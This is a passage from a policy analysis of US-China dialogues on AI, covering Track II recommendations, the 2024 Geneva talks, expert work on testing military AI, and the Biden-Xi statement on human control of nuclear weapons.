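| AI | Set up a high-level dialogue on loss of control, made up of leading laboratories and safety experts | Both governments |
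| AI | Support AI summits, promote red lines at the UN and elsewhere, and invite countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore to discuss extreme risks | Both governments |
| AI | Do joint research in healthcare, biotech and green technology, and hold talks on training data | Both governments |
| Semiconductors | Assess and license chips for uses that don't affect national security, and clarify how companies can get off control lists | Both governments |
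| Semiconductors | Let markets guide investment, and explore projects in the United States that use Chinese batteries and robots | Both governments |
| Semiconductors | Restore academic exchanges | Both governments |
| Semiconductors | Consider easing conference visas for Chinese chip and AI scholars | United States |
| Official talks | Start or revive talks on less sensitive subjects, such as AI in healthcare | Neither by name |
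| Official talks | Include AI companies and telecoms operators, and keep contact points that survive changes of government | Neither by name |
| Official talks | Keep up Track II, and consider a separate dialogue on commercial AI | Neither by name |

Only the visa recommendation names a single government, but some of the others would require more change from one government than from the other. The United States is the country restricting advanced AI chips, so a promise by both governments to license more of them would mostly change American policy. China's equivalent is its controls on rare earths, which the delegates wanted handled separately but in a similar way.

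On testing, the delegates recommended compatible evaluation methods, which they thought were more realistic in the near term than uniform standards. Each country could keep its own rules, but an American regulator reading a Chinese laboratory's test report would understand the results. The delegates also noted that the Chinese word 安全 can mean either "safety" or "security", so even the name of the talks could be misunderstood.

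They were less careful about biology. They recognised that Americans who discuss AI security have biological weapons in mind, but still listed biotech among the fields where national security matters little. An official responsible for preventing engineered pandemics would probably object.

### What changed from earlier rounds

In Suzhou in December 2023, the delegates asked for a shared glossary of AI terms, a Track 1.5 process that included companies, and "AI model review" to check that models didn't pose unacceptable risks. They also wanted the official AI talks, which the two presidents had already agreed to hold, to begin before the AI summit planned for May 2024.

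The October 2024 recommendations were more specific about institutions. In the National Committee's Washington agreement, the delegates suggested that China consider founding an AI safety institute and that the United States support its entry into the international network of such institutes. They also wanted both governments to encourage leading AI companies to test models with that network. China's AI safety network followed in February 2025, but the posted English version of the agreement dates from March, and no public evidence connects the Chinese network to the agreement.

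A year later, the recommendations no longer mentioned the institute, the network or its model testing. The delegates don't explain why, but the most likely reason is the change of administration in Washington. The delegates had also become more worried about AI. This was the first of the three agreements to mention loss of control, red lines and superintelligence, though it was less precise about which organisations should deal with AI.

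In 2024 they asked the governments to "continue" official AI talks and add subjects such as watermarks for AI-generated text and images. In 2025 they asked the governments to "initiate" talks, which suggests that they no longer saw existing talks to build on.

The change on cyberattacks is harder to judge. In 2024 the delegates proposed a "zero option," under which neither country would plant malware in the other's critical digital infrastructure. Drawing on nuclear arms control, they argued that a total ban is easier to verify than a limit, because a single piece of Chinese malware in an American power company's network would prove a breach without anyone having to count the rest. The 2025 recommendation adds AI data centres but covers only attacks, so a country could leave dormant malware in a rival's power grid and still say it had not attacked anything.

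The requests on chips became milder with each round. The Suzhou delegates wanted both countries to avoid restricting AI chips on national security grounds. The following year they asked governments to consider relaxing controls for civilian buyers, with checks on how the buyers used the chips. In Beijing they accepted that American restrictions on the most advanced chips would most likely continue.

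By early December 2026 the National Committee had apparently published nothing from a ninth round. It may have held one and not yet released the text, which usually comes out after a delay. Its other work continued. NCUSCR's *Inside the U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on Climate Finance and Energy Transition* (2026) describes a round of that dialogue held in New York in October, and the US Treasury Secretary gave a speech to the National Committee in November.

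In September, the two governments decided to set up an AI dialogue and incident channel, which fits the delegates' general call for talks. But Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which reported the decision, doesn't mention the delegates' more distinctive proposals, compatible testing and a role for laboratories.

### Why this group can agree on a text

The subject matter makes open discussion easier, because a chip executive can describe lost sales without revealing anything about a weapon, and much of the evidence is public. In Beijing, without disclosing any secrets, the Americans acknowledged that China's rare earth controls affected the US defence industry, and the Chinese acknowledged that those controls could reduce China's market share.

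This can't be the whole explanation, because a ban on attacking power grids is a security matter, and the scientists' dialogues have produced joint texts on loss of control. Unlike the Brookings and Tsinghua teams, the digital economy group states the principle without examining how a particular weapon would fail, so its members have less reason to fear what their names might appear to endorse.

Business participation probably matters more. Intel, BlackBerry, Alibaba and the Chinese camera maker Hikvision all had people at the first meeting. In 2021 the delegates included an Intel lawyer and the chairman of YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips. Such companies may compete, but they all lose business when governments close markets. The agreements largely record what two business communities want from both governments. The Beijing delegates nearly said this when they wrote that experts could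 agree where officials "under short-term political pressure" had not. An official who believes that chip sales strengthen the Chinese military can therefore dismiss the recommendations as lobbying.

The wide agenda also gives the delegations more to trade than they would have in a dialogue devoted only to military AI. NPR reports that in official dealings, Americans tend to worry about cyber weaknesses and loss of control, while the Chinese think more about political stability and making their own hardware. A text that covers both loss of control and chip licences addresses concerns on both sides.

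Finally, the wording is loose enough for the two sides to interpret it differently. The delegates often ask governments to "consider" or "explore" a step, and they never define the "minimally viable" framework they want for governing AI. The English and Chinese versions can also differ. In the English version, the governments should "expand" their approach from broad chip restrictions to assessments and permits, which could mean keeping the restrictions and adding permits. The Chinese version uses 转向 ("turn towards"), which suggests that permits would replace the restrictions. This may only be a loose translation, but Chinese and American officials reading their own versions could expect different policies.

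### What an official could do the next day

Before the US State Department could act on the recommendation against cyberattacks on AI data centres, it would have to decide what counts as one. The same building might train a chatbot, store hospital records and process satellite images for an army. The Pentagon may refuse to give up a military target if the promise covers the whole building, but if it covers only the chatbot, attacking the rest would risk breaching it.

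The delegates also leave unclear what counts as an attack. They don't say whether a spy may copy a model's weights, which would leave every computer running. Nor do they say whether the promise would hold in a war, although in 2024 they had mentioned crisis and conflict. They also don't say whether a government would be responsible if a criminal group in its country shut down a data centre in the other.

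By the end of the day she could ask the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies what they would accept, or add a sentence to the Secretary of State's talking points, but she couldn't send Beijing a draft. She would even have to work out whom to invite to official talks, whereas the 2021 delegates had named the Chinese ministries and American departments needed, including China's Ministry of State Security and the Pentagon.

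The proposed dialogue on loss of control would also be hard to start. It depends on laboratories that were not represented at the digital economy dialogue, and the delegates want it free from "bilateral pressures" but do not say who would protect it. An American company would probably ask its lawyers about export controls before agreeing to attend.

She can do the most with the visa recommendation, because it names one government, one kind of decision and the people affected, and her own department issues the visas. She could ask for the recent refusals of Chinese chip and AI scholars invited to American conferences and check whether the reasons were sound. She would still have to write the test for telling a harmless visitor from a risky one, because the delegates ask only that the United States avoid "unjustified" refusals.

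## The official talks in Geneva in May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi revived their military talks at Woodside in November 2023 and agreed that their governments should also talk about AI. The two governments described this agreement differently. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through government talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) listed AI talks and a working group on narcotics as examples of dialogue and cooperation, without connecting AI with risk. It also reported Xi's complaint that American export controls hurt China's legitimate interests.

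These two texts already show much of what went wrong in Geneva six months later. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement a "modest deliverable" because neither government had explained the format or topics of the talks.

### What each side planned to discuss

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok in January 2024 to hold a first meeting, according to Sun and Liu. In late April, *A Blueprint for a Functional China-US Working Group on AI* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still found little progress in defining the talks. Secretary of State Antony Blinken discussed the talks with Wang in Beijing that month, Martina and Hunnicutt reported for Reuters in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*.

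American officials told reporters they wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI, "with an emphasis on advanced systems," according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Han's *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’* (2024) reported that they also planned to discuss how each country defined "risk" and "safety." The officials were not seeking a joint statement or joint research, and their technology protection policies were "not up for negotiation," according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024).

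Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed China's agenda as technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern." The last item allowed either delegation to raise almost anything. China's main concern was probably US chip export rules, which Washington had revised several times in 18 months. Martina and Hunnicutt noted that Washington was also planning to protect American AI models from China and Russia.

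### Seven hours in a hotel

On May 14, about nine officials from each country talked for seven hours in a Geneva hotel, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American delegation. Its members came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments.

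Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Its other members came from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

The governments then published separate accounts. The White House (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC." According to the Chinese account, which Geopolitechs translated, China wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI governance and took "a stern stance" on American restrictions. According to the same account, both sides saw opportunities as well as risks in AI and remained committed to what the presidents had agreed at Woodside.

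In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), four attendees said that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese dismissed their worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) adds that the Chinese proposed joint research projects, which the Americans had ruled out days earlier.

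Singer attributes the failure to a mismatch between the delegations. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same explanation.

This contrast is probably slightly overstated. The Chinese internet regulator and industry ministry both deal with AI at home, and may well have sent people who understood it. The choice of who led the delegation is more revealing. A Geopolitechs commentary from the time points out that the Foreign Ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on AI governance. Beijing put the ministry's North America department in charge instead, so it seems to have treated the meeting mainly as part of its relationship with Washington.

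Chinese commentators mostly blamed American policy. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) cited experts who thought "US hegemony" was undermining cooperation. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) also expected export controls to remain an obstacle, but acknowledged that the two countries worried about different things. They wrote that American concerns included uncontrollable weapons and interference in democracy, while China stressed national security and social stability. Sun and Zhang, who both work at the Tsinghua center that runs the dialogue with Brookings, suggested starting with small-scale cooperation.

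The Geopolitechs writer called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but thought it was already a success that the two sides had sat down calmly. Manoj Harjani, writing from Singapore in RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), saw the meeting as a useful precedent. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) conceded that the meeting produced no significant results but said the two sides had identified areas of risk that needed more work.

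The Geneva talks met the modest goal that American officials had set in public, an exchange of views, but failed to start a regular dialogue. In August 2024 Sullivan and Wang agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time," according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). The Biden administration left office without holding one, although the two presidents issued their statement on nuclear weapons that November. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that they "didn't seem particularly interested."

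### Chips for safety

If China wanted chips and the United States wanted safety, Washington could have eased its controls on advanced chips in exchange for Beijing's commitment to stronger safety measures. Singer writes that this kind of deal was rejected in 2024 and should be rejected again. He doesn't say who proposed it or on what terms, and neither government's account of the Geneva talks mentions an offer.

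The bargain makes more sense from Beijing's side. US export controls already make computing power scarce for Chinese developers, and promising to test or delay their models would add another restraint at the same rival's request. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese naturally see American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap." An offer of chips would be fairly convincing evidence that the safety proposals weren't just another way to hold China back.

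One half of the deal would be much easier to verify than the other. If Washington licensed 100,000 advanced chips in return for a promise that Chinese laboratories would test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge, both governments could count the chips. Judging the tests would be much harder for the United States, because a laboratory could run a weak one and truthfully report a pass. The United States also couldn't easily take the chips back, and they would help train stronger models, which would make a weak test more dangerous.

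Some Americans also think the United States was too generous in earlier dealings with China. The Los Angeles Times cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and the Obama administration's cybersecurity negotiations, which the US government came to believe had put American companies at a disadvantage.

MacCarthy and Schonander oppose any bargaining over safety. They want each country to adopt safety measures because it finds them useful, and to share what it learns without asking for a concession. The same rule would bar Washington from using safety talks to limit the capabilities of Chinese models. In principle, this addresses the Chinese fear of a trap, but Beijing would have to trust Washington to follow the rule while the chip controls stayed in place.

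### Did Track II put AI on the summit list?

A former senior American official who took part in the Thailand talks of May 2024 told DefenseScoop anonymously that without the unofficial (Track II) dialogues, AI "probably wouldn't have been one of the seven things" the leaders had to announce at Woodside. The participant argued that officials had to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their presidents, and that former officials helped by talking to their old colleagues, sometimes "over a beer."

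Ryan Hass and Colin Kahl, of the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, wrote in an April 2024 essay for Brookings that the teams had worked discreetly partly to "help lay a path" for the two governments to deal with each other directly.

Americans and Chinese had already been discussing AI unofficially for at least four years. But the presidents agreed only that their governments should talk about AI, which is too general to trace to any particular dialogue.

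Ideas from the unofficial dialogues could plausibly have reached officials. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams sent summary reports to government departments, and the American participants in the Thailand talks met Pentagon officials before they left. This shows that officials were listening to some of these groups, but not that anyone briefed the people preparing for Woodside.

Confirmation from inside government is weaker for the AI talks than for the military talks, for which Sarah Beran described what her own White House office had done. The anonymous participant had left government before joining the dialogues and is judging the value of their own work. Sullivan was in office at the time. In his 2026 article, he calls Track II discussions "valuable" but does not credit them with the decision to hold AI talks.

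Other developments could also have put AI on the list. ChatGPT had drawn intense public interest to AI, and in October 2023 Biden issued an executive order on AI and China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative. Two weeks before Woodside, both governments attended Britain's AI Safety Summit and helped negotiate its final declaration. China-US Focus also reports that American and Chinese representatives spent months preparing before the presidents met.

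In these circumstances, the two governments could easily have chosen AI without the Track II dialogues. The dialogues may have made officials more willing to recommend it, or given them a better idea of how the other side would respond. The stronger claim, that AI would probably have been missing without them, rests on one participant's opinion.

### What Brookings authors had proposed

Brookings authors published two proposed agendas before the meeting, so its content is easier to check against earlier texts. Hass and Graham Webster wrote *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* in January 2024, and Hass and Kahl followed with their essay in April. The table compares their main proposals with the public accounts of the Geneva talks.

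| Brookings proposal | Evidence from Geneva |
|---|---|
| Agree that only humans can decide to launch nuclear weapons (January) | Officials shared a wish to avoid a computer-triggered nuclear war, according to The Japan Times; neither government's account mentions it |
| Set expectations for testing and human oversight of military AI (January and April) | Neither government's account mentions it |
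| Discuss AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure and the release of dangerous pathogens (April) | The Americans planned to discuss advanced AI risks, but the official accounts give no examples |
| Discuss deepfakes and the labelling of AI-generated content (January and April) | American officials said election interference was not specifically on the agenda, according to Breaking Defense |
| Develop standards for sharing data on problems such as climate and disease (January) | The Americans ruled out technical collaboration beforehand |
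| Keep export controls out (January) | China protested against American restrictions |
| Keep Chinese domestic surveillance out (January) | The Americans raised Chinese "misuse of AI," which Geopolitechs took to include surveillance |

The closest match is on nuclear weapons, which the teams had also included in their list of shared understandings that April. But the State Department was already publicly pressing China to promise that only humans would make decisions about using nuclear weapons, so American officials didn't need Brookings to suggest the subject.

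The other matches are too broad to show influence, because anyone planning a meeting on AI risk in 2024 would have thought of cyberattacks and pathogens. Officials could have read both essays, and may have heard the same ideas privately, but none of those who have spoken publicly about Geneva credits Track II with shaping its agenda. The essays' most distinctive advice was about what to leave out, and both delegations disregarded it. The evidence that Track II influenced the content of the meeting is therefore weaker than the evidence that it influenced the decision to meet.

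### Why years of talks hadn't prevented the mismatch

Hass later called the Biden administration's attempt "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in the July 2026 Brookings podcast. He said the two sides had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Hass knows the subject well, but he was not in government in 2024, and the delegations had just ignored his published advice. His criticism still raises doubts about Track II, which is supposed to be good at aligning expectations, among other things.

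Part of the answer is that the American officials wanted to compare what the two sides meant by "risk" and "safety," but the longest-running dialogue, between Brookings and Tsinghua, had started with weapons terms and didn't get to "risk" until 2025. The scientists' dialogues did cover runaway AI, but they had met only twice by then.

The Geopolitechs commentary shows how much confusion remained about the term "existential risks". Its writer, who had attended several expert discussions in the preceding months, explains it as the use of AI to control or manufacture nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. The Americans in Geneva were also worried about AI that nobody could control. An American and a Chinese expert could have agreed that existential risk was serious without noticing that they meant different things.

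The choice of participants didn't help. Three weeks after Geneva, Xu and Sun (2024) observed in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* that most people in the AI dialogues came from foreign policy and the military, with few scientists or industry representatives. People with those backgrounds could explain how a faulty drone might start a crisis, but were less able to persuade a sceptical official that a future model might evade its developers' control.

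Still, the experts had anticipated much of the trouble. Hass and Webster had warned in January that the new channel could become a forum for "ritual airing of grievances." The Geopolitechs writer had seen the same argument in unofficial meetings, where Americans asked whether China took existential risks seriously and most Chinese experts cared more about China's right to develop AI and the limits of American sanctions. Some of the Chinese experts also thought their country was ahead on regulation, because its companies had legal obligations while American companies mostly made voluntary promises.

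The dialogues had produced a fairly good forecast of the Geneva talks, but they couldn't change either government's instructions. The US would not negotiate over export controls, and China was unlikely to attend a meeting on AI without protesting against them. Officials might have agreed in advance to confine the complaints to a separate session, but diplomats would have had to arrange that.

American officials disagree about how sincere the Chinese scepticism was. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing was less focused than Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI) and regarded loss of control as "a bit abstract." He thinks Xi and Wang wanted to cooperate, but felt much less urgency. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and attended the talks, doubts Chinese claims to be uninterested in AGI and ignorant of its risks.

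If Sullivan is right, more meetings between scientists might have made the Geneva talks more productive. On Remler's account, though, the Chinese officials understood the danger well enough that further explanation would have made little difference. The Geopolitechs commentary gives Sullivan some support, because its writer had no negotiating position to protect and took AI governance seriously, yet still thought that "concrete research to prove the existence of such risks" might be needed.

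## Retired officers' talks on military AI and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

The experts who met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the Geneva talks, had a narrower subject than the officials and had been discussing it for several years longer. DefenseScoop based its account on two American members of the group. One was Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. The other was the anonymous former official who credited Track II with putting AI on the Woodside list. An expert had suggested AI as a topic for their series around 2018, and the members had since worked on definitions, a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, and testing standards.

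Six months after the Thailand meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the only substantive commitment on military AI that the two presidents made during Biden's term. Shanahan told NPR that the agreement was possible only because of years of quiet Track II dialogue "on this very topic."

### Who was meeting

INHR almost certainly organised the talks, although DefenseScoop doesn't name the organiser or give the number of rounds. INHR's president, Eric Richardson, moderates its events. INHR's *Influence of AI technology and governance developments on the LAWS GGE* (2025), an invitation to a meeting in Geneva, dates INHR's own dialogue to 2018. In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finalise standards for testing military AI. That December, an international group completed a paper on the same subject. CNAS's *Military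 Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises that paper and refers readers to INHR for the full text. The Thailand group planned to discuss AI and biological weapons next, a subject on which INHR has run talks with Chinese experts.

The series also includes participants from outside the US and China. INHR's invitation lists five speakers who had taken part in its dialogue, including the American analyst Lauren Kahn, a retired Indian general and a Russian academic. The Chinese speaker was Zhang Ling, a retired associate professor at the Chinese military's National Defense University. Zhang, a retired senior colonel, is also on the Chinese team for the Brookings talks, according to Tsinghua CISS. Because the two dialogues share at least one member, an idea that appears in both shouldn't count as two independent discoveries.

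The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD), a Swiss organisation that mediates in conflicts, ran a similar process. Its draft *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came out of two years of in-person and online consultations among Chinese, American and other experts, including former officials with backgrounds in the military, intelligence and weapons design. HD wanted them to set aside their governments' public positions and look for limits on AI weapons before these became too common to restrict.

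This may well be the code that Shanahan remembers the Chinese and Americans drafting when he joined around 2020. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue (HD) and CNAS describe the aims and membership of their processes in very similar language, but neither says that the same group took part in both. According to HD's summary of the result, *Code of Conduct on AI-enabled military systems*, the experts agreed that considering restrictions like those in the draft could make the systems safer, which is weaker than agreeing to the restrictions.

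### An accident nobody would believe

The former official told DefenseScoop that the Chinese participants preferred to start with broad principles, and that the Americans used scenarios to show why principles weren't enough. In one exercise, set between invented countries with names like Green-Land and Blue-Land, one country's weapon hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The first country's government explains that its algorithm made a mistake. The players soon realised that nobody would believe this explanation if the countries were the United States and China.

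In the Brookings games, Americans and Chinese were on the same team and weren't told whose weapon had failed. The Green-Land exercise was probably closer to what officials would face, because one country had to convince another that it hadn't meant to kill anyone. It also suggested that a government that can't prove its innocence afterwards has to prepare the evidence beforehand, by testing the weapon properly and telling others roughly how it was tested.

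The participants found it harder to agree on how safe a weapon should be. In a discussion of error rates, a Chinese participant proposed a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans asked whether he could accept a one-in-four risk of an accident, he asked what the loss would be: "One dead American?" The former official thought the participant might have been joking.

The participants also struggled with vocabulary. Shanahan said they talked past each other about lethal autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions. Where the Americans said "system," the Chinese term was translated as "platform." A platform is usually the vehicle, so under a rule that required testing the "platform," an inspector could approve a drone's airframe and engine without checking the software that picks its targets.

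### Testing and human responsibility

The December 2024 paper contains 22 practices, which *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (testing, evaluation, verification and validation) sets out more fully. The experts want militaries to test AI under conditions as close as possible to those of actual use. They concede that this is difficult, since an army may have few chances to collect data on military targets and an enemy may try to prevent the collection. Militaries may have to fill the gaps with synthetic data.

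The experts want systems tested again before each move to a different environment and checked until they are taken out of service. A patrol boat that recognised fishing vessels reliably in the Baltic might fail in the South China Sea, where the vessels look different and there are many more of them. Systems that keep learning in the field need particular care, because they can end up in a state nobody has tested.

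Responsibility for choosing targets stays with human commanders and operators. The experts also ask testers to check whether operators can supervise the system under realistic conditions, which is more useful than only requiring a human in the loop. Testers could, for example, give an operator as many alerts as a battle would produce, include some false targets, and count how many of those the operator approves. An operator who approves nearly all of them is not providing much control.

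The experts want errors by generative AI in weapons and decision support kept within "negligible limits" that developers must state, but they don't propose a figure. Given the argument over 75 percent, they may have found it easier to leave the number to each military.

The practices on accidents address the problem from the Green-Land exercise. The former official doubted that China would let American investigators examine a Chinese accident, and the Pentagon would presumably be just as reluctant to admit Chinese investigators. So the experts ask governments to consider common standards instead: which incidents require an investigation, whether anyone from outside the country takes part, how to protect secrets, and how much to publish. Each country would then at least know what a serious investigation by the other should involve, and could notice if none took place.

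For many of the practices, the experts ask governments only to "consider" something, and most are things a competent military would want to do anyway. That probably made them easier to agree on. They could still be useful as a shared standard, especially because the experts also ask states to publish their criteria for testing and for judging how serious an accident could be.

### When two machines meet

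The 22 practices apply to what a country does with its own systems. They don't help a destroyer captain interpret the actions of an uncrewed boat heading straight for the ship. Governments would need confidence-building measures between militaries for that.

**Marking** would be the simplest. Lights, painted symbols or a radio signal could show that a vessel has no crew, so that the captain doesn't expect anyone on board to answer a call. But a mark can't show what software is running, and the same boat might have a remote operator one day and steer itself the next. Marking could also make the captain more willing to shoot, since nobody on the boat would die.

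Advance notification of an exercise can reduce the risk of misunderstanding. If a navy announces that it will exercise with a drone swarm in a certain area next week, the other side is less likely to mistake the swarm for an attack. Colin Kahl suggested such notices in the Brookings essays on military crises. A government would have to decide how much to disclose, because the size and location of an exercise give some indication of what the swarm can do.

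**Rules for encounters** would govern how the two sides' machines behave near each other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules to stop their warships and aircraft from harassing each other at sea. A version for AI might set minimum distances and forbid one side's drones from making mock attack runs on the other's ships. It would also include Kahl's requirement that a human authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. But two systems may each follow their own rules and still provoke each other. If one boat treats a sudden turn as a threat and the other turns suddenly to avoid a collision, testing each alone would not reveal the problem.

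In the June 2026 essays by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian, a Peking University scholar on the Chinese team in the Brookings talks, proposes a crisis channel for when these measures fail. Officials would use it only to establish whether an anomaly is real, how far it has spread, and whether someone has faked it, without trying to settle blame. They would report the time window, the affected sector, their confidence about who was responsible, any signs of spoofing, and what they had done to contain the problem. The proposal is modest enough to be workable, though a government might hesitate to give even a preliminary view of responsibility that it could later regret.

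### Where AI could enter nuclear command

Drone accidents are dangerous mostly because they might escalate, but a single error with nuclear weapons could be catastrophic, and it could occur at many points in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Nautilus Institute's *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* lists the functions of NC3: detecting a launch, giving warning, identifying the type of attack, supporting planning and targeting, allowing leaders to decide, carrying their orders, and directing the forces.

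AI could help at nearly every step of detecting and responding to a missile attack. It might pick out a missile's heat signature in satellite images, estimate where the missile is going, draw up options for a president, or route messages around damaged networks. A person could still make the final decision while depending on software for everything they knew about the attack.

In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty correctly concluded that the system had malfunctioned, according to the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. He was judging a warning, a stage that comes before the decision to launch. A promise that humans will make that decision does not necessarily cover the earlier stage, although people usually tell this story to show why humans should make the decision.

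Some arithmetic shows why his doubt was reasonable. Suppose a warning system checks for an attack once a minute and gives a false alarm only once in a million checks. At about 526,000 checks a year, it will produce a false alarm roughly every two years. If the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand per year, there will be about 526 false alarms for every real one. Any given alarm is therefore almost certainly false, even though the system is right 99.9999 percent of the time when there is no attack. A president who sees only the words "99.9999 percent reliable" could easily conclude that the alarm is almost certainly real.

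Better software might reduce false alarms, which is one reason to want AI in the system, but people might trust it too much. At the January 2025 Brookings webinar, Jacquelyn Schneider argued that leaders' belief that a system equals human intelligence matters more than whether it does, because they will delegate decisions based on that belief.

AI can also make nuclear war more likely without being part of NC3. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) separately assesses two such risks, AI in non-nuclear weapons and threats to a country's ability to strike back after an attack. Qi explains the second risk: if AI helped one country find the other's missiles, the weaker side might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first. A human would make that decision, but in a worse situation and with less time.

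Qi concludes that the hard problem for governments is managing the whole of a large system of people and machines, with AI embedded at many points, rather than deciding who controls "the button."

### What the presidents agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner." Dawn reported that China's official summary included a similar statement about nuclear weapons.

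The sentence on nuclear weapons in the American account of the meeting does not mention AI, although it appears in a paragraph about AI. The now familiar wording, humans "and not artificial intelligence", comes from Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Lowy Institute found that the American account was otherwise much like the one from the Woodside meeting a year earlier, and that this sentence was the notable addition.

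Jake Sullivan told reporters that the 2024 statement was the first of its kind by the United States and China. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he said that nobody had been about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. He saw a longer-term risk in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and considered the statement a place to start.

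MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the statement was not a formal agreement and that neither country made its policy depend on the other's. In their view, the governments had negotiated only when and how to announce it. That may slightly understate what happened, since Beijing had refused to make a similar statement earlier in the year.

### Whose idea was it?

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue has the strongest written evidence of a link to the 2024 statement. In April 2024, seven months before the Lima summit, Brookings reported a shared understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months after the summit, Kahl reminded the webinar audience of this and said the teams were "proud" that the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he didn't say that the presidents had got it from the dialogue.

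Shanahan's series left a weaker written record. He told DefenseScoop in May 2024 that AI in nuclear command was among his reasons for taking part, so the group evidently cared about it. But the nearest reference to it in the 22 practices is a request that militaries plan for catastrophic errors, especially in "strategic command and control systems." The group completed the paper listing those practices a month after the Biden-Xi meeting.

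Governments and official advisers had also written the idea down much earlier. Most of the official texts in the table come from the Arms Control Association's July 2026 review, *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. The table also includes a public request to China and Russia from Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, which The News International reported in *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

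| Date | Who | What humans should control |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | US National Security Commission on AI (advisory) | Authorising the use of nuclear weapons |
| August 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | The same, including decisions to stop using the weapons |
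| April 2024 | Brookings, on its talks with Tsinghua | The final decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2024 | US State Department, to China and Russia | Decisions on deploying nuclear weapons |
| September 2024 | Summit on military AI in South Korea | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |

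The Lima wording is closer to the Brookings text than to official American policy. The Lima statement and the Brookings text cover only the decision itself, while the American commitment also covers "informing" the president's decision, which includes at least some of the warning and analysis. This similarity does not show that the Lima wording came from the Brookings text, because the 2021 commission and Dean had also used the narrower idea, and anyone who wanted the simplest version would write the same thing.

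The commission had recommended that the United States ask other key states to make the pledge and discuss AI and crisis stability directly with China. The first Brookings scenarios, which included AI and nuclear use, may predate the commission's report. But neither team has published a dated text from those rounds that contains the principle.

The idea could also have come from the government. Kahl was the Pentagon's top policy official when the Nuclear Posture Review came out in October 2022, and he led the American team at Brookings after leaving the department. He would already have known its policy, so his team may have contributed more by explaining the American position to the Chinese than by inventing it.

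Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the talks, gave a different explanation at the webinar, saying the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary." That is hard to believe, because the first six terms the teams compared were about autonomy and weapons in general, none of them specifically nuclear, and the Americans published their definitions less than three months before the summit.

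### What changed Beijing's answer

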